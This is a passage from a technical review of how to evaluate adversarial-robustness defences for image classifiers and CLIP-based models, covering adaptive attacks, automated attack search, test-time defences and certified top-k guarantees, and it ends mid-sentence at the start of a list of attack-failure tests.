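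Even if the first stage is robust, an attacker can still target the second. How many images the two attacks break in total depends partly on whether the same change to an image can fool both networks. Qian and colleagues studied this in a classifier built from ten separate networks, one per class, each trained to recognise its class against all others. The class whose network gives the highest score wins. This design discards no classes, so it has no filter to attack, but it raises the same question of how to attack a defence made of several parts. They tried three methods:

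- "Best arm" attacks each of the ten networks in turn and counts a success if any of the resulting images makes the combined classifier wrong.
- "Top 2" lowers the highest score and raises the second-highest at the same time.
- "Softmax" converts the ten scores into probabilities and attacks the combination as if it were one ordinary network.

The best arm and softmax attacks were about equally strong, and top 2 was weaker. A developer who tested only top 2, because raising the runner-up seemed the obvious way to change the prediction, would have overestimated the classifier's robustness.

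The best-arm method is the closest example to follow for testing a filter, because it attacks one component and then checks the whole system's output. The RPGD experiment did not include that check.

The combined classifier was more robust than a single ten-class network, but the margin was mostly small for larger networks. Under 20-step PGD with an L2 limit of 0.5, it raised accuracy from 47.4% to 55.4% with a small convolutional network and from 61.5% to 63.5% with a ResNet-18. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the gain was 1.2 points with a ResNet-18 and 0.8 with a ResNet-50. These attacks are weaker than AutoAttack, and a stronger attack might erase gains of a point or two.

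Qian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the ten networks' gradients pointing in different directions, so a change that fools one network rarely helps to fool another. A coarse-to-fine classifier with separate networks might benefit in the same way. CODIP probably does not, because both of its stages depend on the base classifier's probabilities, so a change that lowers the rank of the true class may also increase the distance to it.

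Qian and colleagues also tried a transfer attack, computing the altered images on a single ten-class network and testing them on the combined classifier, but it was ineffective. The transfer attack on CODIP should do better, because it computes its images on a component of the defence and not on a separately trained network. Still, the result for the ten networks shows that a transfer attack can be a misleading test, since it made the combined classifier look far more robust than attacks designed for that classifier did.

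## What outside teams found when they re-attacked defences

CODIP's developers tested its filter themselves. Outside teams have re-attacked dozens of other defences. The weak steps in those defences are not class filters, so this evidence is indirect, but it shows how far a defence's published figure can fall once someone designs an attack for its weakest part.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

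In 2017, almost nobody who proposed a defence tested it with an attack designed for it. About a third did so in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether defences tested this way were robust. They chose thirteen from three leading machine-learning conferences before knowing how easily each would break, and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to substantially below the published figures. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

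The new attacks were simpler than the developers' own and used only known techniques. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack that broke some earlier defence, without changing it for their own. Others had chosen a loss that poorly reflected whether an attack was succeeding, so even a perfect optimiser would have failed. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss "consistent" if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Cross-entropy is inconsistent for a class filter, because the change that raises it most may still leave the true class in the top-k set.

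K-winners-take-all (k-WTA), one of the thirteen, also makes a hard top-k selection, but among a network's internal values instead of its classes. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The developers intended this to make gradients less useful to attackers. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, which makes the logits jump. Between jumps the logits barely move, so a gradient describes only a very small region around the current image.

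The developers reported that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacked with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, had 13.1% accuracy with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. They had relied partly on transfer attacks from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks trained separately can differ greatly internally. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

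Tramèr and colleagues first extended the developers' PGD attack from 40 steps to 400. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then estimated the overall slope of the loss over a wider area by averaging across 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% on the ordinary network and 0.16% on the adversarially trained one.

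The second result means that k-WTA removed the protection adversarial training normally gives. A likely reason is that adversarial training needs an attack that finds adversarial examples, and k-WTA had disabled the one used in training.

The same averaging might help an attacker against a complete filtering defence. If the filter discards the true class on some of the perturbed copies, averaging over the copies reveals the sudden drop in that class's score.

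### Attacks that end in the wrong place

Another of the thirteen, published as "The Odds are Odd", tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to the image. For the predicted class y and any other class i, it computes

average of (s(i) − s(y)) with noise + (s(y) − s(i)) without noise,

where s is the logit. If the result is too large for some class i, the defence rejects the image. The first term is large when noise easily changes the prediction, and the second is large when the network is very confident.

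Standard attacks change the prediction but still fail here. PGD keeps increasing the wrong class's lead, which makes the second term abnormally large. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily reverses the prediction, so the first term is large. The developers had also tried PGD with gradients averaged over the noise, but this reduces only the first term.

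Tramèr and colleagues adjusted the attacked image until its logits matched those of an unaltered image from another class. The altered images always fooled the classifier. The developers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but the detector caught only 17% of these images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. It caught none when the attack also averaged the logit-matching objective over the noise.

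An attacker could try to defeat a class filter by copying the logits of an image on which the true class ranks low. But Tramèr and colleagues note that matching logits is hard on adversarially trained networks, which filtering defences commonly use.

A third defence had a weakness that diffusion classifiers could share. It used generative models and random sampling to compute a separate score for each class, partly from how well it could reconstruct the image. The scores varied so much that the defence misclassified the same unaltered image about 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the answer was wrong. Drawing more samples fixes this but takes longer. Sift-and-refine reduces the problem by giving every class the same noise, but an evaluator should still measure how often it discards the true class without any attack.

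### Can a program find adaptive attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, replied that most such attacks recombine a limited set of components, which a program can search. Their tool, A3 (Adaptive AutoAttack), works as follows:

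1. Look for a version of the network that is easier to attack, by removing layers or by using BPDA to replace gradients.
2. Try 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on a sample of 100 images. Keep the best quarter, double the sample and repeat until one combination remains.
3. Set aside the images that this attack breaks and search for another attack on the rest. The standard search builds a sequence of three.

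A3 uses the easier version only to compute altered images and then checks them on the original defence.

Yao and colleagues compared A3 with AutoAttack on 24 models, after adding BPDA to AutoAttack so it could handle defences without usable gradients. On ten models, A3 lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, it lowered accuracy about as much and was typically twice as fast.

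The largest difference between AutoAttack and A3 was on a defence that rejects suspicious inputs. Robust accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack, 39.54% under A3 with a sequence of three attacks, and 26.87% under A3 with eight. The developers' own adaptive attacks had reduced it to 31.6%, so A3 outperformed them only when it used eight attacks.

For the adversarially trained k-WTA network at 8/255, the published results allow a direct comparison:

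| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Developers' own evaluation | 50.0% |
| AutoAttack | 5.40% |
| A3, without the averaging attack in its search space | 2.31% |
| Tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues | 0.16% |

AutoAttack found most of the weakness here. It was less effective against an ordinarily trained k-WTA network with perturbations limited to 4/255, where accuracy was 19.82% under AutoAttack and 11.11% under A3. The tailored attack had reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 0%, but with a limit of 8/255.

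A third k-WTA result shows how much an automated search depends on its time limit. AutoAttack left an adversarially trained network with 64.91% accuracy at 4/255. A3 left it with 63.56% when each attack had at most a few seconds per image, but 17.70% when each had 30 seconds. An evaluator who ran only the short search would have seen two automated tools give similar figures, both at least 46 points too high. The longer search took about 26 hours on one graphics card, and running the attack it found took another 38 hours.

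Yao and colleagues claim to automate the trial and error of designing attacks, but they leave people to invent new kinds of attack. Their tool, A3, can only combine components that someone has already added. It would probably need a loss aimed at the k-th rival class to attack a class filter efficiently, and an evaluator could add one.

### Nine defences that adapt to each image

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* is the closest outside study of methods like CODIP's second stage. It re-tested nine defences that alter the image or the network before classification. It also measured the base classifier on its own, which shows how much each defence adds. The results are for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, except in the sixth row, where the limit is 2/255.

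| What the defence does | Running time, compared with base | Base classifier | Defence, earlier figure | Defence, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer designed for stability | 2× | 53.9% | 57.76% | 52.2% |
| Lowers confidence in every class | 46× | 63.0% | 65.70% | 61.0% |
| Raises confidence in the first answer | 8× | 66.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |
| Makes the image look less "attacked" to a detector | 40× | 49.3% | 52.65% | 43.8% |
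| Restores natural structure in the image | 407× | 59.4% | 63.83% | 58.4% |
| Corrects the network's internal values | 59× | 0.0% | 34.5% | 5.6% |
| Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 518× | 0.0% | 51.02% | 3.7% |
| Purifies the image with a learned objective | 4× | 7.7% | 65.07% | 12.6% |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 0.0% | 69.71% | 33.7% |

The developers reported the earlier figures in every row except the sixth. For that row, the evaluators trained their own copy and repeated the test that had given the developers 50%.

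The first five defences start from a robust base classifier, as CODIP does. The earlier figures put these defences 2.7 to 12.6 points above the base accuracies in the table. When re-attacked, four of them were 1.0 to 5.5 points less robust than the base classifier alone, and the fifth made no difference. The other four defences had weak base classifiers and kept some improvement, but all ended with accuracy well below 50%.

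The third defence could not have helped. It adjusts the image to make the base classifier more confident in the class it already predicts, which leaves the prediction unchanged apart from rare rounding effects. But the extra confidence flattens the loss, which gives PGD and Square Attack little information to use. The evaluators used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% robust accuracy with and without the defence.

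Several other defences looked stronger under transfer attacks than they were. The detector-based defence raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 23.3% to 32.3% when the evaluators computed the altered images on the base classifier. When they attacked the complete defence with BPDA, accuracy fell to 18.2%, lower than with no defence.

The defence with the added layer was tested mostly on clean images, because AutoAttack returns some images unaltered. On 1,000 test images, accuracy against the transferred AutoAttack images was 60.9%, an apparent gain of 7 points. The evaluators then ran APGD with several losses on every image and passed on the altered images even if they hadn't fooled the base classifier. Accuracy fell to 52.2%, although the evaluators hadn't attacked the added layer itself.

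CODIP's gains of 6.67 and 9.19 points on CIFAR-100 were also measured on transferred AutoAttack images. If those tests used AutoAttack's default output, part of the gains may have the same cause. How much is unknown, because CODIP's second stage works differently, but the 8.7-point difference between the two transfer tests is large enough to matter.

### Purifying images with generative models

The last defence in the table is an early method related to diffusion-based purification, in which a generative model cleans the image before an ordinary classifier labels it. This defence adds random noise to the image, removes noise in ten steps and averages the classifier's probabilities over ten such runs.

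The defence's developers tested it with BPDA, treating the whole purification process as if it left the image unchanged. Every step has a usable gradient, so the evaluators computed the true gradient instead and averaged it over 200 random draws. With only ten APGD steps, accuracy fell from the published 69.71% to 33.7%, so about half of the claimed robustness survived this attack.

Newer diffusion-based purifiers have also done poorly under attacks designed for them. *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Mirza, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from DiffBreak, an evaluation of such purifiers, for ImageNet with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. DiffPure, a well-known purifier, keeps 12.11% accuracy with one classifier and 25.00% with another. GDMP, a similar method, keeps 20.70%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50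 with no purifier keeps 34.96% under AutoAttack, though the networks differ, so the comparison isn't exact. The purifiers also need far more computation.

These results do not directly apply to sift-and-refine, which uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier. They still suggest that evaluators should compute the true gradient through the denoising network, whenever memory allows, before concluding that such a defence is robust.

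### Vision-language models in 2026

Much recent work on test-time defences concerns CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers called features. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's features with those of a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the closest match. Developers can add a test-time defence without retraining the model.

Mirza and colleagues propose one called ET3. It treats the similarity scores as logits and defines the energy of an image as

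E(x) = −log Σ exp(s(i)).

The defence takes a few gradient steps on the image to lower this energy, staying within a fixed L2 distance. This tends to raise the logits that respond most strongly to the image. For two classes, Mirza and colleagues prove that the defence restores the right answer if the network is approximately linear nearby and the true class contributes a sufficiently larger share of the energy's gradient than the other class. But these conditions must hold for the attacked image, which the attacker chooses.

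Mirza and colleagues tested ET3 against attacks that ignored the defence, using four adversarially trained CLIP models on 14 datasets at 4/255. ET3 raised average accuracy by 7.83 to 11.36 points. They also ran a stronger test on an ImageNet ResNet-50, using targeted APGD and BPDA through the defence plus a transfer attack from the base classifier, and took the worst result. In that test, ET3 raised accuracy by 2.74 points, from 34.96% to 37.70%. Part of the difference may be due to the change of model and datasets.

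The results for LLaVA, a model that uses CLIP to describe images and answer questions about them, allow a fairer comparison because Mirza and colleagues tested the same versions of it under both kinds of attack. Each score is an average over four datasets, and the last column divides the gain under the adaptive attack by the gain under the non-adaptive one.

| CLIP version inside LLaVA | No defence | ET3, non-adaptive attack | ET3, adaptive attack | Share of gain that survives |
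|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.9 | 16.7 | 4.5 | 23% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 17.6 | 28.9 | 25.0 | 65% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 18.3 | 30.9 | 25.5 | 57% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 24.1 | 32.8 | 31.0 | 79% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 19.7 | 30.9 | 28.6 | 79% |

ET3 keeps most of its gain on models trained with FARE or TeCoA, two forms of adversarial training, but loses most of it on the standard model. Its developers ran this test themselves, so another team might find a stronger attack.

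A rival team has since tested ET3 on standard CLIP. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that under AutoAttack at 4/255, CLIP with ET3 kept 0.3% accuracy on general datasets and no more than 0.1% on three groups of specialised datasets. The larger gains came from adversarially trained versions of CLIP, so the results don't conflict. But a user who added ET3 to an ordinary CLIP model would get almost no protection from this attack.

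Wang and colleagues propose their own defence, BaP, which resembles a class filter in that an early decision determines what a later stage can do. A detector examines the network's internal values, and only the images it flags go on to a second step that tries to undo the attack. An adversarial image that gets past the detector therefore skips the second step.

They tested this with a loss that rewards a wrong prediction and penalises a strong detector response. On ImageNet at 1/255, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 27.2% with a penalty weight of 0.1. With weights of 0.01 and 1, it was 34.0% and 34.7%. A weight between those they tried may be more effective, and accuracy could drop further if an image counted as broken when any of the weights succeeded. The attack used only ten steps and did not target the second step, so 27.2% is a fairly generous upper bound.

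### Higher accuracy under attack than without one

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* that, on ten datasets, their defence for CLIP correctly classifies a higher share of attacked images (93.8%) than of unaltered ones (67.8%).

The method, directional bias-guided defence (DBD), makes 31 altered copies of an image using operations such as cropping, blurring and compression. It keeps the 16 on which CLIP is most certain and measures how their features differ from those of the input image. These differences point in many directions for a clean image, but for an attacked image they tend to point the same way, roughly back towards the features of the image before the attack. If the directions agree strongly enough, DBD moves the features 2.5 times as far along the average direction.

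The 93.8% cannot be DBD's true robust accuracy, because DBD's accuracy on the original images is only 67.8%. The threat model lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 4/255, so submitting the images unchanged is allowed. DBD scored 26 points higher under the 100-step PGD attack than on the unchanged images, so that attack was weaker than submitting the originals.

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows CLIP but not the defence, because CLIP's weights are public while operators can keep their defences private. In this setting, PGD uses the true label to push the image away from the true class, and DBD reverses that push. The attack therefore reveals the true class even for images that CLIP misclassifies when they are clean.

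A control experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. They replaced the true labels in the attack with CLIP's own predictions on the clean images. On six datasets, DBD then classified 66.8% of attacked images correctly, slightly less than the 67.5% for clean images. With no true label to recover, DBD mostly restored CLIP's original predictions, including the wrong ones.

The result is good evidence that DBD can undo attacks designed without it in mind, but very weak evidence about attacks designed to defeat it. An attacker who knows the method could search for images whose altered copies point towards a wrong class, or make the copies' directions disagree so that DBD only averages their features instead of applying a larger shift. The decision to apply that shift is an obvious target because Liu and colleagues found that averaging alone gave 34.8% accuracy across 15 datasets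 and three attack settings, compared with 92.1% when they always applied the larger shift.

### Where AutoAttack was accurate

Tailored attacks do not always lower the figures. Yao and colleagues included five leading RobustBench models among their 24, all of them based on improved adversarial training:

| Model | AutoAttack | A3 |
|---|---|---|
| B10 | 62.80% | 62.79% |
| B11 | 60.04% | 60.01% |
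| B12 | 59.64% | 59.56% |
| B13 | 59.53% | 59.51% |
| B14 | 57.14% | 57.16% |

The largest difference is 0.08 points. These models add no extra step at test time, so A3 had no separate component to target, and all the attacks it found were variants of APGD. They would have missed any weakness that APGD cannot exploit.

For a filtering defence built on a network like these, AutoAttack's figure for the base classifier is probably close to the true value. The developer's claimed improvement over that figure is less certain.

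## What certificates can guarantee about the filter

A certificate proves that no permitted change to an image can alter some property of the output. This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give only an upper bound.

A useful certificate for a class filter proves that the true class stays in the top-k set under every change to the image up to a certain size, called the certified radius. The share of test images with such a certificate is a lower bound on robust top-k accuracy, R(k), but not on the accuracy of the whole defence, because the second stage can still choose a wrong class from the set.

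### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify large networks because it requires no knowledge of their internal workings. It turns a base classifier into a smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the base classifier on each copy, and ranks the classes by how often the base classifier puts each one first. Let p(i) be the probability that the base classifier ranks class i first on a noisy copy.

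The noisy copies of an image and those of a slightly altered version are nearly the same mixture, so p(i) cannot change much. Chen and colleagues use an exact form of this fact. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, moving the image by an L2 distance r changes Φ⁻¹(p(i)) by at most r/σ. In the worst case the true class c loses that much and a rival j gains it, so c stays ahead of j as long as

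r < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p(c)) − Φ⁻¹(p(j))).

With σ = 0.5, p(c) = 0.5 and p(j) = 0.3, the radius is 0.13.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the evaluator estimates them from a sample of noisy copies. The evaluator then uses a cautious lower limit for the true class and a cautious upper limit for the rival. Chen and colleagues accept a 0.1% chance that the limit is wrong, so the certificate's guarantee is subject to that risk.

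### Extending the certificate to the top k

The true class leaves the top-k set only if k rivals score higher than it. At least one of them must have originally ranked k-th or lower among the rivals, so a simple top-k certificate uses the formula above with the k-th strongest rival as j.

A sharper certificate takes into account that only one class can come first on each noisy copy, so the rivals compete with each other for probability. Take the t weakest of the k strongest rivals, and let S(t) be their combined probability. The true class stays in the top k if, for at least one t from 1 to k,

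Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(c)) − r/σ) > Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(t)) + r/σ) / t.

The left side is the lowest probability the attacker can give the true class. The right side is the highest average probability the attacker can give those t rivals. With t = 1, this is the simple certificate.

In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) derived a tight L2 guarantee for top-k predictions under Gaussian noise. "Tight" means nobody can prove a larger radius from the probabilities alone.

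The radius grows with k. In an invented example, σ = 0.5, the true class has a probability of 0.50 and the rivals have 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04.

| k | Radius from the k-th rival alone | Radius when rivals share probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The biggest increase is from k = 1 to k = 2, because the second rival class is much weaker than the first. A larger k also makes it possible to certify images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong, if the true class ranks second or third.

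On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues certified that the true class stays in the top five for 62.8% of images when the L2 size of the change is below 0.5. CODIP's developers used much larger limits, 3.0 and 6.0, on the same dataset. In L-infinity terms, a radius of 0.5 covers a uniform change of only about 0.33/255 to a 224 × 224 photograph, which is less than one step of 8-bit colour. Changing each of the photograph's 150,528 colour values by 4/255 gives an L2 distance of about 6.1.

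### A smoothed filter is a different filter

A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. CODIP's filter ranks the classes without smoothing, so the certificate does not cover it. To get the guarantee, a developer would have to make the filter use the smoothed classifier's ranking.

The smoothed ranking may keep different classes from the base classifier's ranking. Only the first-ranked class on each noisy copy gets a vote, so a true class that always comes second could drop out of the smoothed top 20 even though the base classifier would easily keep it. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) describes a version that avoids this. The base classifier returns k′ labels for each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier keeps the k labels that appear most often in those sets. The method is designed for pictures with several true labels and certifies how many of those labels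 must remain. With one true label and k′ above 1, it would be a smoothed counterpart of CODIP's filter.

Their experiments also show that the size of the guarantee depends on the proof. On the VOC 2007 dataset, with k′ = 1, k = 3 and a radius of 0.5, their certificate guaranteed that 66.4% of the true labels would stay in the set, compared with 51.6% for the 2019 certificate extended to several labels.

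Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image and 1,000 of each ImageNet image to compute certificates. A filter that ran the base classifier on 10,000 copies would need more than five times the computation of CODIP's second stage with k = 20, which takes roughly as much as 1,800 ordinary passes. A deployed filter could use fewer copies, but chance would affect the ranking more.

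Larger radii require more noise, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is at most about 0.80 at the 0.1% risk level, even if all 10,000 copies agree. The best CIFAR-10 classifier of Chen and colleagues had 91.2% accuracy without an attack, and its certified accuracy was 82.2% at a radius of 0.25 and 70.7% at 0.5. For a radius of 1.0, accuracy without an attack fell to 77.3% and certified accuracy to 38.2%. These are top-1 figures, and a top-k filter would do better but face the same trade-off.

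### A certificate against patches

A patch attacker can change pixels as much as they like, but only inside one region of the image, as if they had put a sticker on the object. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CostCert, a top-k certificate for this threat model.

The classifier makes many copies of the image, each showing only a narrow vertical strip, and each copy votes for one class. A patch can affect only the strips that it overlaps. With strips 19 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, it can affect at most 50 votes. For each possible patch position, CostCert works as follows:

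1. Discard every vote that the patch could affect, and count the remaining "clean" votes for each class.
2. Find the smallest number of extra votes that would bring enough rivals level with the true class to push it out of the top k.
3. Compare this number with the largest number of votes that a patch can control. If the attacker cannot afford it at any position, the true class is certain to stay in the top k.

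In an example by Zhou and colleagues, 17 copies give panda 9 votes, dog 4 and cat 4, and a patch can control 3. If the patch covers three panda votes, the clean counts are 6 for panda, 4 for dog and 4 for cat. Pushing panda into third place takes four extra votes, two for dog and two for cat. The attacker has only three, so panda stays in the top two.

Earlier certificates compared the true class with one rival at a time. If dog and cat could each reach 7 votes, these certificates allowed for the true class, panda, coming third. But this counts the attacker's three votes twice, once for each rival, and with 1,000 classes it can count them 999 times.

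The table gives results on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image. Both certificates use the same classifier.

| k | Top-k accuracy without an attack | Certified, one rival at a time | Certified by CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 49.8% | 59.4% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 51.2% | 63.6% |
| 5 | 87.7% | 52.1% | 66.4% |

At k = 5, the better proof adds 14.3 points without changing the classifier, so a low certified figure can reflect a weak proof rather than a weak filter. PatchGuard, an earlier method that also ignores some suspicious votes, certifies 43.5% of images at k = 1, slightly more than CostCert, but 62.2% at k = 5, which is less than CostCert. With a patch 96 pixels wide, PatchGuard certifies no images, while CostCert certifies up to 57.3%.

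CostCert could certify a defence's first-stage filter against patches, but not against the small changes that CODIP is meant to resist, because an attacker who can alter every pixel slightly can affect every strip and therefore every vote.

### Does a certificate for the second stage survive the filter?

Suppose a proof shows that the second stage, given all the classes, ranks the true class first under every permitted change. If each class's score does not depend on the others, the true class still ranks first after the filter removes other classes. The whole defence is then guaranteed to classify correctly if the filter keeps the true class under every permitted change. If the filter is proved to do this up to radius r₁ and the second stage's proof holds up to r₂, the guarantee for the whole defence holds up to the smaller of the two.

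Sift-and-refine, which drops classes whose loss is too far above the lowest, has no proof for its filter. The two theorems in the main text of the paper by Chen and colleagues concern the smoothness of the diffusion classifier and the likelihood of noisy images. Chen and colleagues support the sifting with measurements of accuracy and speed. The algorithm can remove the class that would have won. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the first-round losses are 1.6 for the true class and 1.0 for a rival, it drops the true class, even if that class would have had the lowest total loss over all noise levels.

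Chen and colleagues apply randomised smoothing to the complete algorithm, and smoothing works with any base classifier, so the certificates they report for ImageNet are valid even if the filter sometimes discards the right class. Each noisy copy of the input goes through both sifting and refining, and the final answer counts as one vote. Each time the filter wrongly removes the true class, that class gets one fewer vote, which reduces the certified radius but does not invalidate the proof.

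On 512 ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, this gave a certified accuracy of 46.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 38.3% at 0.5, with 54.4% accuracy on unaltered images. The guarantee applies to the vote over many noisy copies, not to a single run of sift-and-refine on a submitted image.

Chen and colleagues also derived a certificate for the plain diffusion classifier, but adding a filter would invalidate it. They proved that each class probability changes by at most a fixed multiple of the L2 size of the change to the image, so a large enough gap between the top two probabilities guarantees that a change of a given size won't alter the predicted class. Their proof assumes that the full loss is computed for every class. With a filter, a tiny change to the image can push a class across the threshold and make its loss jump to infinity, so the bound no longer holds.

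This certificate was already weak. Its radius cannot exceed 0.39, and the average was 0.0002 until Chen and colleagues reweighted the noise levels, which raised the average to 0.156. They caution that the new weights may have made the classifier less robust in practice, since the classifier now relies more on very noisy images.

### Fewer labels, but one more classifier to certify

Coarse-to-fine classifiers might get better certificates for a different reason. In *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) point out that removing labels never narrows the gap between the true class and its strongest rival, and the certified radius depends on this gap. When they computed smoothing certificates on CIFAR-10, the average radius rose as the label set became smaller.

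The larger radius helps only if the first stage sends the image to the right group. An attacker can fool either stage, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues take the hierarchy's guarantee to be the smallest among its component classifiers. Suppose that, on some image, the first stage has a radius of 0.3 and the second has 0.8. The hierarchy then guarantees only 0.3, which is worse than the ordinary classifier it replaced if that classifier had a radius of 0.5. If each group contains only one label, the second stage cannot fail, but the first stage has to solve the original classification problem.

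Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore require a first stage that is either made robust by training or reads inputs that are hard to alter. For road signs, they determine the shape from laser measurements instead of camera pixels. This protects the first stage against changes to the picture, but the guarantee then holds only if the attacker cannot interfere with the laser data.

They also attacked hierarchies with two groups using PGD. These results are upper bounds and not certificates, but they show what happens when an evaluator attacks only one component:

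| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Hierarchy, one component attacked | Hierarchy, all components attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.77% | 59.11% | 45.46% |
| MNIST | 87.13% | 90.42% | 84.72% |

On CIFAR-10, attacking only one component overstated accuracy by 13.65 points, although the hierarchy still beat the ordinary classifier. On MNIST, the hierarchy did better than the ordinary classifier when only one component was attacked, but worse when all of them were.

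### Bracketing the true value

An evaluator who has both a certificate and an attack for the same filter can confine R(k) to a range. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 images and k = 20, a certificate proves that the true class stays in the set on 520 images, and an attack removes it on 310. The other 170 are undecided, so R(20) lies between 52% and 69%. A better proof or a stronger attack could settle some of them.

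Now suppose that attacks on both stages leave the complete defence with 460 correct answers. A separate certificate covers the second stage on 300 images, of which 250 also have a certificate for the filter. The defence has a full guarantee only on those 250:

| | Lower bound from certificates | Upper bound from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Filter keeps the true class | 52% | 69% |
| Complete defence answers correctly | 25% | 46% |

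A certificate's lower bound and an attack's upper bound can be compared only if they refer to the same filter and threat model. Jia and colleagues certified a top-5 accuracy of 62.8% on ImageNet, while the ranking attack in the CODIP paper reduced even the top-20 accuracy of CODIP's filter to around 60%. These figures are compatible, although the lower bound is above the upper bound, because the networks differ and the attack on CODIP's filter probably allowed changes six times as large. Neither the smoothing certificates nor CostCert applies to CODIP's unsmoothed filter, so they cannot rule out any accuracy from 0% to about 60% for changes of that size.

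## How to evaluate a defence with a known weak step

The available certificates do not cover an unsmoothed filter like CODIP's, so an evaluator has to rely on attacks. A failed attack is informative only if it targeted the weak step and was working properly.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out principles for such tests and a checklist of common mistakes. They call the checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences do not. Applied to a defence with a class filter, their advice leads to this procedure:

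1. State the threat model and the claimed robust accuracy in advance. Without a fixed limit on the attacker, no experiment can contradict the claim.
2. List every stage of the defence and how it can fail. An attacker needs only one failure.
3. Attack the filter alone and measure its robust top-k accuracy at several values of k. This takes little computation if the filter is an ordinary network, and it gives a ceiling for the whole defence.
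4. Attack the second stage while the true class is still available to it. The filter test cannot detect these errors.
5. Run the complete defence on every altered image from steps 3 and 4, and attack it directly if the computation is affordable. An image that fools one component may not fool the whole.
6. Test the attacks themselves, because a faulty attack and a strong defence produce the same high score.
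7. Report a result for each stage and a combined figure that counts an image as robust only if it withstood every attack. The combined figure measures the defence, and the stage results show what needs repair.

For a defence like CODIP Top-k, the list in step 2 might look like this:

| Stage | What can go wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Input preparation, such as rounding | The attacker's change disappears, or the gradient does | Save the altered image, reload it and classify it again |
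| Class filter | It discards the true class | Raise the k-th rival above the true class |
| Second stage | It picks a wrong class from the survivors | Make the distance to a rival shorter than the distance to the true class |
| Random steps, if any | The answer changes between runs | Average gradients over many draws and repeat the final test |

### Measuring the filter

The evaluator should test the k that the defence uses and several values on either side, with a separate attack for each. The results also provide checks on the attack:

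- At k = 1, the filter attack is an ordinary attack on the base classifier. If it leaves accuracy well above AutoAttack's figure, it is probably too weak at larger k as well.
- An image that pushes the true class out of the top 20 also pushes it out of the top 10. Every success at k = 20 therefore counts at all smaller values, even if the attacks designed for those values missed it.
- Carlini and colleagues point out that an L-infinity limit of half the colour range lets an attacker turn any photograph into a plain grey picture. A filter keeps the same classes for every such picture. With k = 10 and 100 equally common classes, it can keep the true class on at most 10% of images, so a higher measured figure at this limit means that the attack is faulty.

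Keeping k secret does not make the filter safe, because an attacker who aims for a large k also defeats every smaller one. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot work it out, as with an encryption key.

### Testing the attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the attack's iterations and checking that it does not succeed more often. They also suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. If random noise breaks images that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs to be improved. Anyone who invents an attack should first try it on a model known to be weak. For a filter attack, an ordinarily trained network with the same k would work.

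Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks of this kind into six automatic tests:

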